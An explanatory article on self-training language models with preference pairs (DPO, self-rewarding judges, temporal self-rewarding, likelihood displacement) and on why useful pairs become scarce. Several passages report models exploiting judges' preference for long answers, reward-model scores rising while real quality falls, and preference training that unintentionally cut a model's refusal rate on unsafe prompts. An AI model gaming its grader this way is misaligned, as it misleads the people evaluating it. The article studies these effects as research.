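# Self-training on preference pairs without a separate reward model: response diversity and the shrinking supply of useful pairs

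## Preference pairs, DPO and the question of who picks the winner

Self-training on preference pairs is a family of methods for improving a language model with its own answers. For each prompt, the model produces several answers, some procedure labels one as better and one as worse, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Most such systems label the answers with a reward model, a second network trained to score answers as a proxy for human preference. The systems discussed here have no reward model, so they need another source of labels. In both kinds of system, the model's answers tend to become more alike and more evenly good after several cycles, which makes useful pairs hard to find.

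### A model as a distribution over answers

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives π(y | x), the probability of answer y to prompt x. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. Sampling draws an answer from this distribution one token at a time. Two samples for the same prompt usually differ, and the temperature setting controls by how much.

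After pretraining, a model can continue text but follows instructions poorly. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. SFT involves no comparison between answers, whereas a preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

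The established way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model r to the pairs, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that, for a prompt x, a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.

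### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the two steps collapse into one. The goal of RLHF is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between the trained model and the reference model. That problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

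In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that everything sums to one. The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), with y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one:

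$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each term inside σ is an implicit reward, r̂ = β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It measures how much more probable the answer y is under π_θ, the model being trained, than under π_ref, the reference model. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair and no scoring network, and training involves no sampling. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

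Most of what goes wrong later in self-training is visible in the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first factor is a weight between 0 and 1. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. The weight falls towards 0 for pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin and rises towards 1 for pairs it ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

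The second factor, which sets the direction, is the parameter change that raises the chosen answer's probability minus the one that raises the rejected answer's. If the two answers are the same text, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair, whatever its label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this to near-duplicates in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, proving that the size of the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The weight cannot make up for a small difference, since it never exceeds 1. The constant varies from pair to pair, so the bound doesn't determine how fast learning fades as answers become more alike. The bound depends on similarity rather than quality, so two equally good answers with nothing in common can still produce a large gradient, which will follow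 the label even when the label is little better than chance.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards, so it can decrease even as the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert points to a run with a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the chosen answers' log-probability drifted down.

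### Why a method without a reward model usually comes with one

DPO became popular largely because it removed the need for a reward model, yet a typical recipe for iterative DPO begins by training one. Both are possible because the DPO loss takes the label on each pair as given, wherever it came from. In the original setting, people compare pairs of answers once, or developers download a labelled dataset, and training runs over that fixed set without a reward model.

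By the second round, the model has changed, so developers sample new answers to keep the data on-policy, meaning generated by the current model. No human has compared these answers, and the loss can't be computed until something decides which answer is y_w and which is y_l.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, lay out the usual solution. Developers first fit an explicit preference model to the human-labelled pairs. In each round the current model writes several answers per prompt, the preference model picks out the best and the worst, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. An invented example shows the middle step. A prompt asks for a two-sentence explanation of the tides, the model writes five answers, and the reward model scores them:

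| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.9 | 0.4 | 3.1 | −0.6 | 2.2 |

Answer C becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one, with a gap of 3.7 points between their reward-model scores. A, B and E go unused. DPO trains the model on this pair and those from thousands of other prompts, and the updated model writes the next round's answers. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest as the conventional rule and five samples per prompt as a common number, though they also found rules that work better. The reward model can be larger than the model being trained. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) runs three such rounds on a model with 3 billion parameters and scores the answers with a reward model of 13 billion.

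Zhang and colleagues give some reason to think that a separate reward model is more than a convenient substitute for human labellers. They compared ordinary DPO with three-round iterative DPO, using the same starting dataset and 2.8-billion-parameter model for both and a separate "golden" reward model as the source of truth. Iterative DPO reached an average win rate of 72.7%, against 63.3% for ordinary DPO, but took 2.67 hours to train rather than 0.92. Fresh answers may explain part of the gain, but the way the best and worst answers were picked may also matter. A DPO-trained model mathematically contains an implicit reward model, but at this scale it was worse at picking them from a batch than the explicit preference model, although both had learned from the same pairs.

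The same experiments show how heavily iterative DPO depends on its labeller. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the original labels, the average win rate fell to 37.6% for ordinary DPO and 11.3% for iterative DPO, which got worse with each round.

### Four sources for the label

A reward model is one source of the preference label. It is popular mainly because it can score an answer to any prompt, including an open-ended one.

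In self-judging, developers prompt the model being trained to grade its own answers, pair the highest- and lowest-graded answers as before, and run DPO. This needs no second network at labelling time, but training changes how the model grades as well as how it answers, and its grading may get better or worse.

Labelling by origin skips scoring, so it takes no work beyond obtaining the answers. The developer decides in advance that answers from one source count as chosen and answers from another as rejected. For example, human-written answers may be chosen over the model's own, or a large new model's answers over those of a small old one, as *TSO* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2024) does for part of its data. The method assumes that one source is better on average, but for any single prompt the supposedly worse source may have written the better answer.

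When a task has a definite final answer, the preferred response can be chosen by checking each response against that answer. *HS-STaR* (2025) pairs correct sampled solutions with incorrect ones. If no reference answer is available, a majority vote can replace it, with the most common final answer among the samples treated as correct. Checking against a reference is exact but works only for tasks such as mathematics, or code with tests. Voting fails whenever the most common answer is wrong.

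The first two sources have become harder to tell apart in large-scale practice than they are in research papers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models with reward models tailored to each domain. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the same system replaces the usual score-producing reward model with one that works from written rubrics, and that the model being trained fills this role itself. DeepSeek's pipeline uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO, and Lambert thinks DPO now leads "to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". The labelling problem arises with either method.

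### What a separate reward model costs, and how it goes stale

A reward model is expensive because it has to be good. *Llama 2* (2023), on a family of chat models from Meta, reports that reward-model accuracy was still improving with more data and larger networks, and treats that accuracy as one of the best available predictors of the chat model's final quality. Developers therefore have an incentive to keep collecting labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for its social chat models, which went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. The preference models started from a 70-billion-parameter network, trained annotators ranked answers, other models predicted user behaviour, and each development cycle included a new stage of reward-model training.

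Scoring more answers per prompt also takes more labels, so a fixed labelling budget covers fewer prompts. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, measured the effect of this limit. With 128 scored answers for every prompt, the DPO-trained model beat its starting point in 67.3% of comparisons. With a budget equal to two labels per prompt, scoring 128 answers at a time covered only one prompt in 64, and the win rate fell to 52.9%. The limit matters most when people do the labelling, though these experiments used a reward model in place of human labellers.

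A less obvious drawback is that the reward model needs updating. It is trained on answers from one model, which then changes during its own training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the resulting mismatch. The remedy there was to keep collecting human labels during training and to retrain the reward model 19 times after its first fit. This was important for summarisation but made little difference for simpler style tasks.

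Without such a remedy, the reward model's scores keep rising while quality as judged by humans stalls or falls, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They prove that if the reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, even unlimited comparisons of the original model's answers will in general fit it to those answers rather than to the ones the current model writes. New comparisons would fix this, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and retraining the reward model after every update would take too much compute. As a compromise, they give more weight to old pairs that the current model would be likely to write, and retrain the reward model at intervals. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) instead updates the reward model on comparisons between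 the new model's answers and its predecessor's, mixed with older preference data.

Training can avoid decay over a short run. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps of reinforcement learning against a frozen judge whose probabilities they had calibrated beforehand. The model scored 76.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76.9% from training on the answer key, and they saw no sign of it exploiting the judge's errors. But on problems the model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, when only 17% were. The judge was also about fifteen times the model's size, at 26 billion parameters.

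Leaving out the reward model saves the work of building and maintaining it, but the preference labels can still go out of date. For example, if answers from one source are always labeled as chosen, those labels become outdated once the model being trained writes better answers than that source.

### The chat benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from four tests of open-ended chat. In all of them another language model does the grading.

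- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. The judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer, and the result is a win rate, often in a "length-controlled" version that corrects for the judge's liking for long answers.
- Arena-Hard works the same way on 500 difficult prompts taken from real users.
- MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, which the judge grades from 1 to 10.
- AlignBench is a Chinese-language test with 683 questions, also on a scale of 1 to 10.

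A method that learns from an AI judge's preferences has some advantage on tests of this kind because the grader may share those preferences, so small differences between methods deserve caution.

### Three ways the supply of pairs shrinks

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that as models improve, their own answers are not diverse enough to keep yielding good chosen and rejected examples. "Shrinking supply" refers to three separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

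Fewer prompts may yield any pairs. *HS-STaR* caps the number of pairs for each problem at the number of correct or incorrect solutions, whichever is smaller. If five of eight samples are correct, the problem gives three pairs, and if all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect, it gives none. The same can happen with a reward model, and *BEACON* (2025) drops any prompt whose 16 sampled answers all receive the same score. But exact ties between continuous scores should be rare, so prompts are lost this way mainly when answers are checked for correctness.

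The quality gap may also narrow, so that every prompt still yields a pair but the chosen answer is barely better than the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect by sampling 200 answers per prompt and choosing pairs by their position in the spread of rewards. When the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer two below, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2. When the rejected answer was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the model reached 34.6%. Even those pairs left the model no worse than it started, so a narrow gap seems to waste training more than it harms the model, at least over a single round with a competent labeller. In self-training, the two answers often become more alike as the gap narrows. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025),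 on a system for emotional-support conversations, reports that chosen and rejected answers became more strongly correlated from one iteration to the next.

Finally, the pairs may grow less varied as a collection. Each pair can have a reasonable gap between its two answers while all of them show the same contrast, such as a tidy layout over an untidy one. *DIVE* (2025) attributes this to preference training itself, which tends to reduce diversity further with each round because each round samples from the model that the last one narrowed. Drawing more answers gives limited help. In *DCRM* (2025), going from five samples per prompt to eight raised the trained model's benchmark scores by less than one point. The suspected reason is that all the samples came from a single model, which limits how different they can be.

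## The model as its own judge: Self-Rewarding Language Models and the closing quality gap

A reward model usually stays frozen while the language model improves, so its accuracy limits what training can achieve. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that limit by having one model both write and grade the answers. Grading is an instruction-following task, so training that improved the model's answers might improve its grading too. Most later work on self-judging starts from their algorithm, including the work that measured how the quality gap closes.

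### The 2024 algorithm

Yuan and colleagues started from the pretrained model Llama 2 70B and two sets of seed data built from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. One set has 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human answers. The other has 1,630 grading examples, each with a prompt, an answer, a short justification and a score. Open Assistant has no justifications or scores, so a fine-tuned copy of the model generated them, and the researchers kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. Supervised fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M₁.

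Each later model comes from one round of the following steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
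5. DPO trains the current model on the pairs.

The grading prompt tells the model to add one point for each of five criteria an answer meets. The first three are relevance, coverage of a substantial part of the question, and a useful answer to its basic elements. The fourth is a comprehensive, well-organised answer written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth is expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. Before any training on grading, the fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of answer pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with one that described the five grades as multiple-choice options.

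| Model | New preference pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | none | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M₂ | 3,964 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M₃ | 6,942 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Answers and grading both improved, as Yuan and colleagues had hoped. But most of the grading improvement came from the seed examples, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added three more points. The number of pairs grew between rounds, but that number depends on how many prompts the developers generated and how often answers tied.

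The win rates are not corrected for answer length, which more than doubled. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models, so length probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 57.5% for M₁ to 53.1% for M₃. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary because they had run three iterations in a single setting, and they expected the improvement to level off.

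### How coarse scores produce ties

A single grading can give only six scores, from 0 to 5, and some are much more common than others. So many seed examples received a 4 that Yuan and colleagues discarded some of them to even out the scores.

Averaging three gradings allows sixteen possible scores and breaks many ties, but it may break them at random. Suppose four answers are equally good, and each grading is independently 4 with probability 0.8 or 5 with probability 0.2. With one grading per answer, all four answers tie on 41% of such prompts, which then yield no pair. With three gradings, only 9% yield no pair. The other 91% each yield a pair in which the winner is random, and DPO trains on these pairs as it would on any others.

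*IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested five-point grading by smaller models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Mistral 7B Instruct scored the better answer higher in 17.4% of pairs and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in 49.8%. The paper reports that the models often gave both answers the same score. Guessing would give 50%, so Mistral's figure is probably so low because ties counted as failures. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' model, these models had not been specifically trained to grade.

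### Three changes to the judge

In their own method, Implicit Preference Optimization (IPO), Garg and colleagues ask the model whether an answer is appropriate and measure the probability that its reply begins with "Yes". The score is p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)), which can take any value between 0 and 1, so exact ties become rare. In one of their examples, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67 and a faulty one scored 0.35.

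This raised accuracy on RewardBench to 78.1% for Mistral and 77.7% for Qwen, although Mistral scored only 61.3% on chat questions. After one round of DPO on pairs labelled this way, Mistral's average over five benchmarks rose from 50.8% to 54.4%, compared with 53.1% when a separate reward model supplied the labels. (The paper reports an average of 53.5% for the starting model, but its five scores average 50.8%.) One round isn't enough to tell whether finer scores still produce useful pairs as the model's answers converge.

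*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses no grading prompt. Its method, DICE, starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO on an existing preference dataset. DICE samples 16 answers per prompt, scores each by the model's implicit reward, with the previous round's model as the reference, and pairs the best with the worst. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study, instead scores each answer by its log-probability alone.

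Without correction, the implicit reward scored longer answers so much higher that chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to length, set so that the average length difference is close to zero. It also takes half of each round's pairs from the original dataset to limit forgetting.

The length penalty produced most of the gain in the first round. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 started at 12.7%. It rose to 13.3% with neither addition, 18.9% with the penalty alone and 19.0% with both. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, two rounds of DICE raised the rate from 18.2% to 27.6%, whereas training with a prompted judge that scored answers from 0 to 5 raised it to 21.8%. The researchers suspect that the coarse scale gave too little signal once most answers were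 good.

The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's preference on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, while a separate reward model trained on the same dataset matched it on 62.4%. Zhang, Zhou and Cai found the reverse at 2.8 billion parameters, so neither kind of scorer is better in general. Chen and colleagues used a finer score but still saw no continued gain beyond three rounds.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, keep the implicit reward but place less trust in its verdicts. When two answers are about equally good, the method still has to call one of them better, and DPO treats the guess as fact. CREAM estimates how much guessing is going on by ranking five answers per prompt twice, once with the current model and once with the previous round's. The consistency rate C is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then uses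 each pair in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w\succ y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l\succ y_w)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the margin between the two implicit rewards equals log(C/(1 − C)). The margin therefore settles at about 1.4 when C is 0.8 and at zero when C is 0.5, whereas ordinary DPO keeps increasing it. Because C is an average over the whole round, the loss softens every label by the same amount, even when one response is clearly better.

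CREAM helped most when self-judging made the model worse. On Llama 2 7B, two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with the implicit reward lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. Training with a separate reward model, helped by the benchmarks' answer labels, raised it to 59.4%. On Llama 3, CREAM ended at 83.4% and ordinary self-rewarding at 80.7%. With CREAM, successive models' rankings also became much more consistent, though two models can agree on a wrong ranking.

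Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions and compared its verdicts on its own answers with those of an outside judge, GPT-5. The two agreed 84.8% of the time at the start, and three rounds of training raised answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%. They then repeated the training after deliberately reversing some of the correct verdicts. When agreement started at 80.6%, quality rose by only 0.3 points, and when it started at 72.1%, quality fell by 13.3 points.

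A control run with a frozen judge separated the harm caused by wrong labels from the harm caused by the self-judging loop. Both runs shared the first update, with agreement starting at 72.1%. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by a further 12.8 points with self-judging but by only 0.1 with the frozen judge. The errors compounded because each update changed the judge as well as the answers. The level of agreement needed varied with the model and the task, which may be why self-judging helped Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model but damaged Llama 2 7B.

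### A gap nine times smaller

Even an accurate judge yields few useful preference pairs once the answers are nearly alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* tracked the pairs through four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the model graded its own answers with the five-point prompt. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then rescored the chosen and rejected answers so that changes in the self-judge's scoring would not affect the comparison. Over the four rounds, the average gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two answers grew more similar.

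| | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.96% | 8.73% | 6.3 | 4.81 |
| Round 1 | 10.99% | 13.29% | 6.7 | 5.33 |
| Round 2 | 15.71% | 17.00% | 7.7 | 5.60 |
| Round 3 | 17.08% | 17.54% | 9.4 | 5.74 |
| Round 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% | 8.8 | 5.66 |

Wang and colleagues' benchmark scores show that the training signal weakened but did not vanish, a milder result than the collapse of the training process they describe. The first two rounds each added about five points to the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, and the last two added 1.4 and 2.6, while Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores peaked in round 3. Even late in the run, training on comparisons between answers worked better than imitating the best ones. When the same starting model was fine-tuned only on its highest-rated answers, its win rate never exceeded 7.33%.

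The ninefold figure may also overstate how far the answers converged. On a five-point scale, the measured gap must narrow as answers approach full marks, even if a careful reader could still tell them apart. The self-judge also chose the pairs that GPT-4o-mini scored, so if its choices became less accurate, the average gap would shrink even if the answers stayed as varied as before. The representations did grow more similar, however, which suggests that some of the convergence was real.

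### The bound on the DPO gradient

Wang and colleagues explain the weakening with their bound on the DPO gradient. If h_w and h_l are the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected answers, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\|\le C_{w,l}\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

The proof treats the gradient of an answer's log-probability as a smooth function of the answer's vector and follows it along the straight line from h_l to h_w. The gradient can't change by more than the length of the line multiplied by its fastest rate of change along the line. That fastest rate is the constant C_{w,l}, which is finite because a continuous function always has a maximum on a closed line segment. As the two vectors come together, this product goes to zero as long as C_{w,l} stays bounded, and so does the learning signal.

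The proof assumes a one-to-one correspondence between answers and points in a continuous space, with a smooth conversion between their probabilities. But real answers are strings of tokens, so most points in the space correspond to no answer. The proof also drops the conversion factor when taking the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which is valid only if the mapping from answers to vectors stays fixed. Training changes this mapping because the model computes the vectors.

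The measurements don't quite match the theorem either. The bound uses the distance between the vectors, while the researchers tracked cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths.

A smaller gradient also doesn't necessarily lead to proportionally smaller steps, because Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. If every pair's contribution shrank equally, training could continue at nearly the same pace, though random labelling errors would make up more of what the model learned. The bound therefore makes it plausible that the model learns less from pairs of similar responses, and it is compatible with a win rate that keeps rising.

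### When similar pairs lower the chosen answer's probability

Training on pairs whose answers are similar but not identical can make a model worse. The DPO loss allows the chosen answer's probability to fall, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied in *Unintentional Unalignment* and called likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

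The subtraction in the DPO gradient explains this. A language model stores an output vector for each token, and training on this pair moves the model's internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two words have in common, including their negative meaning. The remaining difference may point towards words with unrelated or even opposite meanings.

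A similar calculation applies to longer answers. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After one small gradient step on a single pair, the change in the chosen answer's log-probability is proportional to

$$\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

The expression is zero when the two answers are identical, in line with the bound. If g_l points in nearly the same direction as g_w but has a larger norm, the expression is negative and the step lowers the chosen answer's probability. Razin and colleagues derived a score of the same form that takes less computation, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal vectors over each answer's tokens, and the score is ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖². A higher score predicts more displacement.

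They tested the prediction by training several models on sets of 512 preference pairs, grouped by similarity. The chosen answers' probability fell more for pairs with higher CHES scores and rose for the lowest-scoring pairs. Neither of the more obvious measures, the number of edits separating the texts and the similarity of the answers' final internal vectors, predicted displacement. The convergence that Wang and colleagues measured is therefore not enough to show that displacement occurred in their runs.

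In the most serious case, Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own answers to unsafe prompts. They sampled two replies to each prompt and marked refusals as better than compliance. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals, and a reward model chose the better one. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although its only purpose was to make the model refuse. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but larger shares did not, so this method required discarding at least 85% of the pairs.

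Displacement is often harmless in general chat training, because the probability moves to other good answers. Self-rewarding may also have some accidental protection, because self-judges tend to favour the longer answer, while the high-scoring pairs often had the longer answer on the rejected side. A length correction like the one in DICE would remove that protection.

### Rejected answers from the past, chosen answers from the future

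Wang and colleagues' remedy is to stop drawing both answers from the same model. Early in training, the model still writes plenty of poor answers, and these remain available if developers keep a copy of the starting model, M₀. Better answers than the current model can write are harder to get, so the method trains a temporary successor to write them. (*TSO*, whose developers compared it with a self-rewarding variant, also uses answers from older models.)

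For each prompt, a round starting from the current model Mᵢ runs as follows:

1. Mᵢ and M₀ each write seven answers, and Mᵢ grades all fourteen.
2. The best answer from Mᵢ becomes the chosen one. The worst of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO trains a copy of Mᵢ on these pairs. The result is the temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, which Mᵢ grades. If the best of them outscores the chosen answer, it takes its place. The rejected answer stays the same.
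5. DPO trains Mᵢ on the revised pairs to produce Mᵢ₊₁, and the future model has no further use.

To see how each change widens the gap, suppose the current model's answers to a prompt score between 3 and 4, the starting model's worst answer scores 1, and the future model's best answer scores 5.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 (current model) | 3 (current model) | 1 |
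| Rejected answers from the past | 4 (current model) | 1 (starting model) | 3 |
| Full method | 5 (future model) | 1 (starting model) | 4 |

The labels still come from the model's own scores, regardless of which model wrote the answers. An answer from M₀ becomes the rejected one only if it scores below every answer from Mᵢ. In the first round, Mᵢ and M₀ are the same model, so including M₀'s answers only provides a larger sample from which to pick the worst.

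The full method needs two DPO runs per round, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. This equalises the number of training runs but not the number of answers sampled. The full method generates and grades 21 answers per prompt in each round. If ordinary self-rewarding draws seven, the full method samples 50% more answers over the whole comparison (42 per prompt against 28).

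### How much the remedy gains

On Llama 3.1 8B, two rounds of the full method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Using past rejected answers without the future model gave 29.06% after four rounds, so past rejected answers account for nearly all of the gain on this measure. The future model adds more to the length-controlled win rate, which was 19.92% for ordinary self-rewarding, 25.73% with past rejected answers only and 27.94% for the full method. Wang and colleagues did not test the future model without past rejected answers.

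The advantage held in most of the other models tested. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rate after the final round, with the length-controlled rate in brackets.

| Model | Starting model | Self-rewarding, four rounds | Full method, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% (3.0%) | 3.4% (3.4%) | 8.2% (3.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% (8.7%) | 19.7% (19.9%) | 29.4% (27.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% (11.5%) | 18.1% (21.5%) | 35.9% (34.0%) |
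| Mistral 7B | 8.5% (12.7%) | 27.6% (25.5%) | 35.2% (30.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.8% (20.0%) | 32.9% (35.6%) | 33.7% (38.7%) |

At 70 billion parameters, the win rate rose by only 0.75 points, or about six of the benchmark's 805 questions, although the length-controlled win rate rose by 3.1 points. Ordinary self-rewarding was still adding three points in its fourth round at that size, so there may have been less of a problem to fix. At 3 billion parameters, the win rate more than doubled but the length-controlled rate did not change, so the apparent gain probably came from longer answers.

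Training also lengthened answers at 8 billion parameters, from an average of 1,324 characters for the starting model to 1,882 with ordinary self-rewarding and 2,063 with the full method. An eight-point advantage remains after correcting for length, so length doesn't explain most of the improvement. The correction matters more when an outside judge grades the answers. Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with Auto-J 13B, a separate model built for evaluation, and the win rate reached 35.40% after two rounds. But the length-controlled rate fell from 26.61% after the first round to 19.87% after the second.

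The full method's best win rate still beat that of ordinary self-rewarding when either the 6-billion- or the 13-billion-parameter version of Auto-J was the judge. The benefit of drawing the two answers from different models therefore doesn't depend on the model grading itself.

Wang and colleagues name two limitations. Their method amplifies the improvement that self-rewarding produces, so it cannot help if self-rewarding fails completely. They also did not combine it with methods that train the judge, such as meta-rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgments.

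The ablation also suggests that old rejected answers become less useful after a few rounds. With them, Llama 3.1 8B reached win rates of 11.61%, 19.69% and 27.20% in the first three rounds, but gained less than two points in the fourth. Its length-controlled win rate slowed similarly, gaining about one point in the last round. Old rejected answers can keep the measured gap wide, but they mostly contain mistakes the current model no longer makes.

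## How much variety post-training removes: the Olmo 3 checkpoints

Taking rejected answers from an older model helps because the current model's own answers have grown similar. Self-training may be only part of the cause. Before self-training, most models go through post-training (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning), which can also remove variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much variety these stages removed in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the weights after every stage.

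### Thirteen checkpoints from one base model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters. One is the pretrained model, Base, and the other 12 were trained from it in three lines.

- The Think line reasons in writing before it answers. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO followed on about 200,000 preference pairs, each with a chosen answer from a larger model and a rejected one from a smaller model. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers.
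- The Instruct line answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT data came from more sources, and a GPT model judged some of its preference pairs.
- The six RL-Zero checkpoints skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied RL directly to Base, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

The preference pairs came mostly from other models, so these checkpoints show the state a model is usually in when self-training starts, not the effect of self-training.

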